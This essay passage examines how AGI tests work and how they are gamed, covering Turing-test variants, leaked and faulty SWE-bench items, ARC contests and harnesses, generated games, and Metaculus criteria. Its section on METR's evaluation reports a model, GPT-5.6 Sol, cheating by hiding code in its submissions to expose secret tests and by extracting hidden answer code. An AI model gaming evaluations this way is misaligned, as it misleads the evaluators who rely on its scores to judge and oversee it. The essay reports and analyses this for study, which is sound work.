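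Shorter tests are a poor guide to how two hours of conversation would affect the results. *Inverse Turing Bench* found no simple relationship between the length of a conversation and how easily people or software could judge it. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people trying to pick out human group discussions from machine-generated ones succeeded 61% of the time. They did best with discussions of eight posts and were close to chance with 16, possibly because they lost focus. But they were only reading, whereas a judge who is taking part can use the extra time to go back to an earlier answer or set a trap. The Finnish judges did take part, and gave several provisional verdicts during each game. By the end they were undecided much less often, but hardly any more accurate.

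There is even less evidence about expertise. In San Diego, people who said they knew a lot about language models, or who often used chatbots, were no better at spotting them. This is slight evidence against using expert judges, but using chatbots often is not the same as practising how to expose them, and nobody told these judges after each round whether they had been right. The students did better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus slang and places to have lunch, but GPT-4.5 still fooled them most of the time. Temtsin and colleagues kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the games against GPT-4-Turbo, because Turing had said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines. Following Turing's instructions strictly therefore rules out the test that Barnett described.

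Expert confederates might make as much difference as expert judges. Jones and Bergen's human confederates were ordinary participants who earned nothing extra for seeming human, and a bored person typing short answers looks a lot like a machine playing a bored teenager. An expert trying to prove they were human would write at length and do things that language models are known to do badly. Next to that expert, a machine that gave five-word answers and claimed not to know much would probably make the judge suspicious well before the two hours were up.

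## How is a single test gamed, and do fresh questions prevent it?

Someone who reads a test result as evidence of general intelligence first infers that the machine has the ability the test is meant to show, such as repairing software or working out the rules of a new game, and then infers general intelligence from that ability. Gaming undermines the first inference because it improves the result without improving the ability. The second inference is weak when the test is narrow, because the ability, though real, is only a small part of general intelligence.

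A test can be too narrow or easy to game without being both. The napkin-folding robot's near-perfect result shows only that it can fold napkins, though there is no reason to think anyone gamed it. Hardly anyone would call an exam with 10,000 questions from every school subject and every trade narrow, but if the answer key leaked, a candidate could get full marks by memorising it. Broadening a test, for example by adding fifty other chores to the napkin test, fixes narrowness but doesn't stop candidates from memorising a leaked answer key.

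A developer can game a test by accident, because training data drawn from a large part of the Internet may include the exam. This inflates the score as much as including the exam on purpose.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that nobody can tell from a success alone whether a machine used a general method or one that works only on that test. His example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement, and a full board has over 12 million of them. A person might notice that every domino covers one square of each colour and that the missing corners were the same colour, so the dominoes can't fit. Both methods give the right answer, but the colour argument works just as well on a ten-by-ten board, which has about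 259 billion arrangements when full.

Roitblat calls it a fallacy to infer the method from the success. In strict logic he is right, but inconclusive evidence can still be useful. An examiner who switched to a much larger board and allowed one minute for the answer would learn a lot about the candidate's method.

### Questions seen in training

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repairs, each based on a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and removed the ones with obvious faults.

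OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit from February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that gave the function another name would fail.

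If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, barely above what the best models had already scored.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the questions. OpenAI had GPT-5 try to get details of the problems from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce exact wording from the description or the original human-written fix. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's ID number.

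Faulty tests and leaked questions make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the problem doesn't state, an honest programmer will fail it, but a model that remembers the name from its training can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 successes may not all have come from memory, but they added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, about as much as six months of progress at the top of the table.

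OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it is hardly neutral, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed". The leak may well have been accidental, since many developers train their models on open-source code.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Some tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass.

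### A program built for one contest

François Chollet published the first ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and the puzzles in the final test were secret, so memorising answers was useless.

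Kaggle, a website that hosts programming contests, ran the first ARC competition in 2020. The winning program relied entirely on brute force and scored about 20% on the secret puzzles. According to *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), it applied ready-made operations to pieces of a grid, then more to the results, until it found a combination that turned the example inputs into the example outputs.

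The runner-up searched in a similar way, using 50 hand-written operations. These can form 6.25 million possible chains of four and about 39 trillion chains of eight, so the search quickly becomes difficult as rules get more complicated. This approach still did far better than neural networks at the time. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no deep-learning entry in 2020 scored above 1%, while all of the contest's entries combined could have solved 49% of the secret puzzles.

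The winner wasn't impressed. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) quotes him: "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI".

Whether the program gamed the test is debatable. It solved puzzles it had never seen. If the test was meant to measure skill at grid puzzles, the program had some of that skill, but only a narrow skill. Chollet, however, wanted the puzzles to measure how well a system learns. A person had done much of the intelligent work before the contest began, by thinking of the useful operations and writing them down. By Chollet's standard, the program gamed the test, because its score rose without the intended ability. The dispute over persona prompts also depends on what a test is for.

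### Help from the harness

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. In ARC Prize's full results, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

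TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the model lost the oldest part of that record too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the software summarise old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from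 13.3% to 38.3%.

A person who forgot their plans after every move would also play badly. The two settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, so the higher score looks more like the result of removing a handicap than of gaming the test. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to win using only the notes it chooses to keep, but it now publishes both kinds of score.

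Other harnesses give help that is much harder to defend. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, describes harnesses that researchers built around three of the public games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

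A reasonable way to judge a harness is therefore to test whether the improvement carries over to tasks its designers hadn't seen. Keeping a model's reasoning should help with almost any long task, whereas replaying moves helps only with the game they came from.

Observers also disagree about how companies choose which scores to publish. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less suspicious, because scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch while the model, harness and grading are still changing.

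Publishing only the best of several runs can inflate a model's score even if the model hasn't improved. If chance alone made the score vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a company that ran the evaluation 12 times and published the best result would gain about 3 points on average. That could change which of two closely matched models ranks higher, but it couldn't explain a gap of 37 points.

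### Cheating by the model under test

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness.

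METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
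|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Counting every cheat as a failure may give too low a figure, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting confidence interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

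Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's explanation that the model is too eager to finish and interprets instructions too permissively, assuming it may do anything the user hasn't forbidden. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Some of this behaviour may therefore be closer to misunderstanding the rules than to deliberately breaking them. That affects how much we should blame the model or its developer, but not what the result proves. Extracting a hidden answer may take considerable computer security skill, but it doesn't show that the model could have written the software.

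Cheating of this kind was a minor worry when candidates were simple programs. The brute-force program from 2020 could not have gone looking for the answers. More capable models can, so the problem may get worse as the systems become more interesting to test.

### Measuring learning instead of skill

One defence of relying on a single test is that gaming comes from fixed questions. If every question were new to the candidate, it could not memorise the answers and would need intelligence to pass.

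Chollet gave this idea its best-known form in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates his definition of AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems that nobody designed or trained it to solve. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 matches and the other after 20 million, they are equally skilful, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Developers can increase a system's skill with more training data or hand-written rules, but these don't so easily give it the ability to learn from a few examples, provided that the task really is new.

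The players also need to start with similar knowledge, so ARC puzzles require only what small children know, such as basic arithmetic, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist.

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency directly by counting moves. For each level that a machine completes, its basic score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of moves a typical successful human needed and $a$ is the number the machine needed. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize caps the credit for beating the human, so that a machine that finds a two-move exploit in a 20-move level can't use it to make up for failures elsewhere.

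This formula measures only part of what Chollet had in mind, because it counts the moves a machine makes after it starts a game but not the practice it had beforehand. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A machine could achieve that by learning quickly from very little experience, or by training on a million similar games first, and it would get the same score either way.

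### How quickly the scores rose

ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice, and each version has had less time before machines made large gains.

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20%, Kaggle winner, 2020 | 55.5%, MindsAI, 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24%, Kaggle winner, 2025 | 54%, Gemini 3 Pro with a harness from Poetiq, late 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, at release | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness, September 2026 |

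The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the contests limited computing power and the tests of commercial models mostly didn't. On ARC-AGI-2, the Kaggle winner's entry cost about $0.20 per puzzle, while Gemini with its extra harness cost about $31. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives a result between these two, 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20. Scores on the two older versions have risen since the dates in the table.

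Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow for a few weeks and then very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, below the best score at release. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and Astra reached 62.7%. The rise could reflect better learning, more practice on similar games or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

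### Hidden questions of a familiar kind

ARC Prize kept the final puzzles of its first two versions hidden, but Chollet and his co-authors believe that models still overfitted to them, meaning that they learned their training material too closely and do worse on anything different. Their evidence comes from a check of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as plain numbers with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers, so its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

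*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could exploit this familiarity without seeing any of the hidden puzzles. A model makes up puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process millions of times. Each hidden puzzle would still be new to the model, but it would probably resemble one the model had practised.

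The colour code is fairly good evidence of familiarity, but weaker evidence of gaming. Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't measure how many points the familiarity added, or tell whether developers gave their models this practice by accident or on purpose. They also think the models made genuine progress, since earlier language models couldn't adapt to such puzzles at all.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize set up its own small game studio and tried to make the 110 hidden games different in kind from the 25 public ones. To find out whether two games were too alike, the designers checked whether one program could solve both with at least 50% less code than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably shared an idea that a player could carry from one to the other.

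The designers also had to make sure that people could solve the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and it qualified only if at least two completed every level. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public set, so a typical person would fail a pass mark of 100%. By the same measure, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with its reasoning kept.

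### A program that writes new games

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people to end up with 135, which is a lot of work for a set of questions that may be useful for only a few months. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed gg-bench, which produces new games on demand with much less work.

Researchers had OpenAI's o1 write rulebooks for 1,000 two-player games, along with code to run them, for a total of $1,162. In Prime Claim, for example, the players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 25. Claiming a prime adds its value to the player's score. Claiming any other number does the same but also gives the opponent the sum of that number's factors. For each game, the researchers trained an opponent by having a program play against itself. They then removed games that crashed, ran too long or lacked a suitable opponent,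 which left 126. Stronger versions of the trained programs beat the chosen opponents 91% of the time on average, so the games were winnable.

A language model gets the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and plays each game 30 times. In 2025, ordinary language models won about 7–9% of their matches, and models trained to reason at length won 31–36%. The best model, o1, won only 36% of matches at games it had invented itself. These models are now old, but the result still suggests that a model can write tests too hard for it to pass, so examiners may not run out of difficult questions as soon as models improve.

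However, a supply of new games doesn't guarantee variety. Filtering raised the share of games about choosing and manipulating numbers from 20.3% to 36.7%, probably because such games are the easiest to program correctly. The share of combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. Another filter removed games with enormous numbers of possible moves, such as word games. The remaining games are all two-player, turn-based games with explicit rules, written by one model.

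Verma and colleagues also released their software. This lets other researchers check the work and make new games if the old ones leak, but a developer could use it to make thousands of practice games for a model. The games in the next test would then be new but similar to those the model had practiced on.

### What new questions leave untouched

Novelty works best against memorised answers, and does less about the other ways of gaming a test.

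| Problem | Effect of new questions | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions seen in training | They stop memorised answers, but not practice on close imitations | Hidden questions that differ in kind from the public ones |
| Faulty scoring | None, and new questions may bring new faults | People who attempt and check every question |
| A system built for the test | They help if they need ideas its designer didn't foresee | An unannounced change of task |
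| Help from a harness | They defeat stored solutions, but not general help such as better memory | Published scores for each harness |
| Cheating by the model | None | Records of what the model did, and answers kept out of its reach |

New questions don't prevent cheating by a model that can read the hidden answers. Generated questions may even make cheating easier if nobody has time to check the software that runs them. Verma and colleagues played through 10 of their 126 games by hand and found that all 10 followed their rulebooks. That is encouraging, but if 10% of the games were faulty, a random sample of 10 would still include no faulty games about a third of the time.

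The methods that make ARC-AGI-3 fair also make it narrow. To avoid rewarding knowledge, its designers left out language, numerals, recognisable objects and cultural conventions. To test reasoning and not reflexes, they made a world that doesn't change while the player thinks. The player also never has to persuade anyone or handle a physical object. But people use their intelligence mostly on things they already know something about, in a world that keeps changing while they think. Even a perfect score, earned without gaming the test, wouldn't show whether a machine could do any of that.

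The coffee test uses unfamiliar kitchens and the hostile conversation uses improvised questions, so both can be unpredictable while still drawing on the ordinary world. However, nobody can say how new a particular kitchen or question was to the machine, or whether two candidates faced equally hard ones.

Astra's results show why the difference matters. It cleared almost every hidden game with the Provider Adapter but mostly failed the harder of RoboCurve's two robot-arm tasks. Whatever caused those failures, its ARC-AGI-3 score alone was not a good basis for predicting how it would perform with robot arms.

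Chollet doesn't treat any one version of ARC as final. He wrote in 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a much stronger standard than a high score on any fixed set of puzzles, and it partly answers the complaint about narrowness, because the tasks could be of any kind. It also implies that one test isn't enough, because a team that searched only among grid games might run out of such tasks years before a team that also tried kitchen tasks and two-hour conversations.

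## What do proposals that demand both kinds of test require?

Harnad's Total Turing Test requires the candidate's behaviour to be indistinguishable from a person's, both in conversation and in the physical world. The candidate doesn't have to look human, because Harnad thought audiences had already learned from film robots not to judge a machine by its body.

### Why Harnad added a body

Harnad's main reason is the symbol grounding problem. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, he compares a machine that has only words to someone trying to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone. The entry for "kettle" mentions boiling, the entry for "boil" mentions heat, and a reader who has never encountered any of these things finds only more words they don't understand. Harnad doubted that a machine could talk sensibly about objects for long without having dealt with any. If he was right, a machine would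 need most of a robot's abilities to pass the typed test.

Language models are evidence against this, at least as a prediction about conversation. LLaMa-3.1-405B learned from text and still passed Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test. Harnad had much longer conversations in mind, so the result doesn't refute him, but machines seem to need far less contact with objects than he expected.

Harnad also wanted a test that would survive the Chinese Room argument. The philosopher John Searle, who understood no Chinese, imagined following a rulebook for Chinese symbols so well that a Chinese pen pal suspected nothing. He concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. Harnad replies that this argument doesn't extend to seeing. If Searle receives a camera's output as symbols, he is doing only part of the machine's work, so his failure to see doesn't show that the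 machine can't. If he also does the camera's job by looking at the objects himself, he sees them.

People who care only about what a machine can do may not care whether it really sees, so Harnad's comparison with physics is more useful to them. A physicist who had to explain only some motions of some objects could invent endless wrong laws that fit, but fewer would fit as the number of motions grew. Similarly, many narrow programs could imitate a small part of what people do, but far fewer could imitate most of it.

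Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, pointed out a conflict in Harnad's position. Harnad holds that private experience is the only evidence of a mind, and that no behaviour makes a mind even probable. If so, a robot's behaviour is no better evidence than a pen pal's, and adding a body to the test gains nothing. This is a good objection to using the test to detect minds, but it has much less force against using it to detect general intelligence, because general intelligence is an ability and behaviour can be evidence of ability.

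In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad later ranked the possible tests, from toy fragments of human ability (t1) through typed conversation (T2) and full robotic ability (T3) to a match of the internal workings (T4). Nobody can test "everything people can do", so an examiner who wants T3 has to choose a sample of tasks.

### Four tasks for one system

Barnett made such a choice in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a Metaculus forecasting question written two years before his question on long, informed, adversarial conversations. Seven months before Barnett's 2020 question, Anthony opened an easier one on the same site about "weakly general" AI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The general and weakly general questions each list four tasks.

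| | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Action | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |
| Knowledge or language | At least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a question set by Hendrycks and colleagues | At least 90% on Winograd sentences |
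| Technical skill | At least 90% on interview-level coding problems from the APPS benchmark | The 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages |
| Who should be able to do it | At least some humans | A typical college-educated human, easily |

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the general question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which gives the criteria in full. Participants in the conversation can exchange files as in an ordinary messaging app, which gives judges more ways to test them. For example, a judge could ask for a photograph of a spoon balanced on the candidate's left shoe, then another of the same scene from behind. A person could take both in a minute, while a machine without a camera would have to generate two convincing and consistent pictures.

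The model car tests whether a machine can follow written instructions using hands that the developer may supply. Unlike the coffee test, it involves no stranger and no house to explore, and because the question specifies the kit, a developer could practise on that exact kit for a year. Assembly still requires sustained precision. If it took 200 steps and one mistake ruined the car, a robot would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time to have an even chance of finishing.

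The question set by Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Because of the 75% floor, a high average can't make up for a low score in one subject. A system that scored 91% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last would average about 90.5% and still fail.

For the coding problems, the question requires "top-1 strict accuracy", meaning that the system submits one program per problem and that program must pass every test case. This prevents a developer from generating many programs and keeping the best. A model that solved a problem on 60% of independent attempts would solve it at least once in five attempts 99% of the time.

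The criteria require less repetition in the other two tasks. The system must be able to pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough, as it is for the car. A robot that finished the car only 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and the developer could publish only the success.

The question can also resolve without a demonstration, if a developer makes a confident and credible statement that its system meets the criteria, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he selects decides by majority that it does. Huang announced that AGI had arrived, but he didn't claim that Astra could do these four things, and the question was still open in late October 2026.

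### What the word "unified" rules out

A company could meet, or nearly meet, all four requirements today by combining four specialised programs. This is the "big switch statement" that worried Adams and colleagues. The question therefore requires a single unified system, integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or name the parts of the car and report its progress as it builds. According to a note reproduced on Manifold, this requirement is meant to exclude a set of sub-systems cobbled together for tasks like these, not to add a test of introspection.

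The examples are easier to satisfy than the principle. A developer could connect a language model to an unrelated car-building program and have it describe what the program was doing. The combined system could name parts and report progress even though the language model contributed nothing to the assembly. An examiner could expose this by changing the task, for example by removing the left door from the kit. A unified system should be able to use what it understood from the instructions to decide what to do next, while the language model could only report that the program had stopped.

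HomeBody, the kitchen robot that Astra directs through five ready-made skills, is harder to classify. Calling the whole system unified seems fair because Astra does most of the reasoning, and people also have reflexes and spinal circuits that they don't consciously control. But the more of the work the ready-made skills do, the closer the system comes to a collection of separate programs, and the wording leaves the boundary undefined.

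### Which parts still decide the outcome

The knowledge requirement is probably close to being met. OpenAI's o1 averaged above 90% on these questions in 2024, so the 75% minimum in each subject is the likelier obstacle. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) gave a median date of January 2026. Even a system that always gave the right answer would fail if more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, because it would score below 75% there.

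The coding requirement is harder to assess because developers now rarely publish APPS results. Models that repair real software should do well on interview questions. But even a few bad test cases can lower strict accuracy, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that a respected benchmark can contain many.

The remaining requirements are the conversation and the model car. The passes in Jones and Bergen's study came after at most 15 minutes of typed conversation, without pictures or sound. Nobody seems to have shown a robot building a detailed model car kit from its instructions. With RoboCurve's robot arms, Astra was reliable only at putting a block in a bowl, which is much easier than building the car.

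Forecasts suggest that the car is the bigger obstacle. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was May 2029 for the separate question on adversarial conversation and June 2033 for the general question. The two questions had different forecasters, and their conversational tests differ in detail, but the general question's exam questions and coding problems can't easily explain a four-year gap.

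### The weakly general question

The easier question needs no robot. Its language task uses Winograd sentences, which require some knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the piano, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" means the door. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, note that researchers consider this challenge defeated because machines have reached 90%.

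In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves through an underground maze of ladders, keys and traps. The game became notorious among AI researchers because a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score has almost nothing to learn from. The 100-hour limit makes the game a test of efficient learning, because it allows only 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, while researchers have commonly trained Atari-playing programs on 200 million.

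In March 2026, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported Mollick's suggestion that only the Atari game remained. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 the SAT. The weak question also requires a single unified system to pass every test, but this may be only a formality, since a newer model could probably match the older ones at language and mathematics. The game looks within reach too, because Astra does well at unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, though *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time and those games don't.

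At least one version of the SAT condition requires the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT papers. Training data drawn from much of the Internet very likely includes more than that, and an outsider has no easy way to count them. Taken literally, the condition could disqualify a system that excels at mathematics.

Crediting GPT-4.5 with the Turing test is the most doubtful part of the tally. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest of the four tasks because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weak point can keep attacking it. In the prize final, each of four judges questioned a program and a human for 25 minutes, so every program faced 100 minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 won five-minute games against ordinary participants.

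### A contest that nobody holds any more

Nobody can settle the matter by entering a program for the Loebner Prize, because the contest no longer runs. It last used its traditional format in 2018, and the final contest, in 2019, was very different and had no judges. The weak question does not depend entirely on the contest, since it requires a test "of the type" that would win the silver prize, but somebody now has to decide which tests belong to that type.

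The old contest doesn't clearly show how hard the test must be. Its selection round consisted of 20 fixed questions without follow-ups, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize* includes a guess that a suitably trained GPT-4 could have answered them indistinguishably from a person. The final was far harder. Metaculus's administrators have said they interpret the requirement as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because past judges asked Winograd-style questions. This interpretation excludes an easy test, but it doesn't specify how long the conversation must be or how much the judges must know.

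To win the silver prize, a program had to fool at least half the judges. If four judges could only guess, at least two would be wrong 11 times out of 16, so a program that nobody could tell from a person would still fail 31% of the time.

A question tied strictly to the real medal fared worse. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened two years after the final contest, and its handful of forecasters gave a median date of July 2031. A month later, Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous". A combined test is more vulnerable to such problems than a single one because each part depends on a contest, exam or dataset that may disappear, leak or turn out to contain mistakes.

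### When forecasters expect a pass

The medians for both questions have moved back and forth.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | Not available | 4 April 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Metaculus's latest figures come from about 1,800 forecasters on the weak question and 1,900 on the general one. Between June and October 2026, the median forecast on the general question moved more than two years closer. Astra's release in that period may well be the reason. Over the whole 20 months, however, the median moved seven months further away, despite very large gains on benchmarks. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about robots, or about whether anyone will run the tests.

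The middle half of the forecasts runs from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general question. For the weak question, it starts on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast was made. If the weak question, like the general one, takes its date from the first public description of a system that people later judge to qualify, a forecaster can reasonably bet that a qualifying system already exists. Earlier forecasts are a reason for some caution, though, since The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median for the weak question that has already passed.

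### Wider lists

Gary Marcus has proposed longer lists and offered to bet on them. In 2022, he offered Elon Musk $100,000, which Musk didn't take up, on what AI would be unable to do in 2029. There were five tasks:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
- Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
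- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus presented the kitchen task as an extension of Wozniak's coffee test. It is a considerably better test, because a cook has to make many dishes and training a robot on one drink wouldn't be enough. But Musk would have won the bet if machines managed three of the five tasks, and they could do that without attempting the kitchen one.

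At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a list of ten tasks for a bet that runs to the end of 2027. The list keeps the films, novels, code and proofs, and adds short biographies, legal briefs, unfamiliar video games, Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. The tasks cover a very broad range of subjects, but none involves a kitchen, and a machine without a body could win the bet for Brundage.

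Adams and colleagues' scenarios cover more of the physical world. Besides the coffee test and the virtual school pupil, they include learning video games in general, learning what a child learns at preschool, and understanding stories and scenes. Adams and colleagues offered these as milestones for researchers who disagreed about where to start, and didn't require one system to complete them all. Video games and story comprehension also appear on Marcus's lists, which suggests some agreement about what a broad test should contain. Zhan and colleagues would still call the choice subjective, because researchers who prefer physical, creative or economic tasks have no common standard for choosing among them.

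### Would most people fail?

An obvious objection to these lists is that hardly any human could satisfy them. If general intelligence is what ordinary people have, a test that ordinary people fail must measure something else. Harnad similarly objected to critics who demanded that a computer match Einstein, since almost everyone would fail that test too.

The complaint is correct about the general question. When Hendrycks and colleagues published their question set, untrained online workers scored 34.5%, and they estimated that experts answering in their own fields would score about 89.8%. To pass, one system must do slightly better on average than a different expert in each subject. Under the question's terms, at least some humans must be able to complete each task, but they can be different humans for different tasks.

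The weak question is more modest, but its tasks are not all as easy for a typical college-educated person as they are supposed to be. It requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which by definition about three quarters of candidates don't exceed. If 25% of people could reach that score, 60% could finish the Atari game in time and the two abilities were unrelated, only 15% could do both.

Marcus and Brundage's list is even more demanding. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and this objection is sound. Three of the tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, and a system may skip only two tasks, so it has to do at least one of these. Even the programming task is beyond most professionals, who don't reliably write 10,000 lines without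 a bug. Forrester's paper also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, which seems unfair because the list is nearly two years older than Astra.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the test. In *Peeking Behind the Screen*, French compares an overly hard test to one that certifies people as strong only if they can lift an enormous rock. Anyone who lifted it would be strong, but failing wouldn't show that someone was weak, and the same problem affects his seagull test. A machine that failed one of these lists could likewise be as generally intelligent as an ordinary person.

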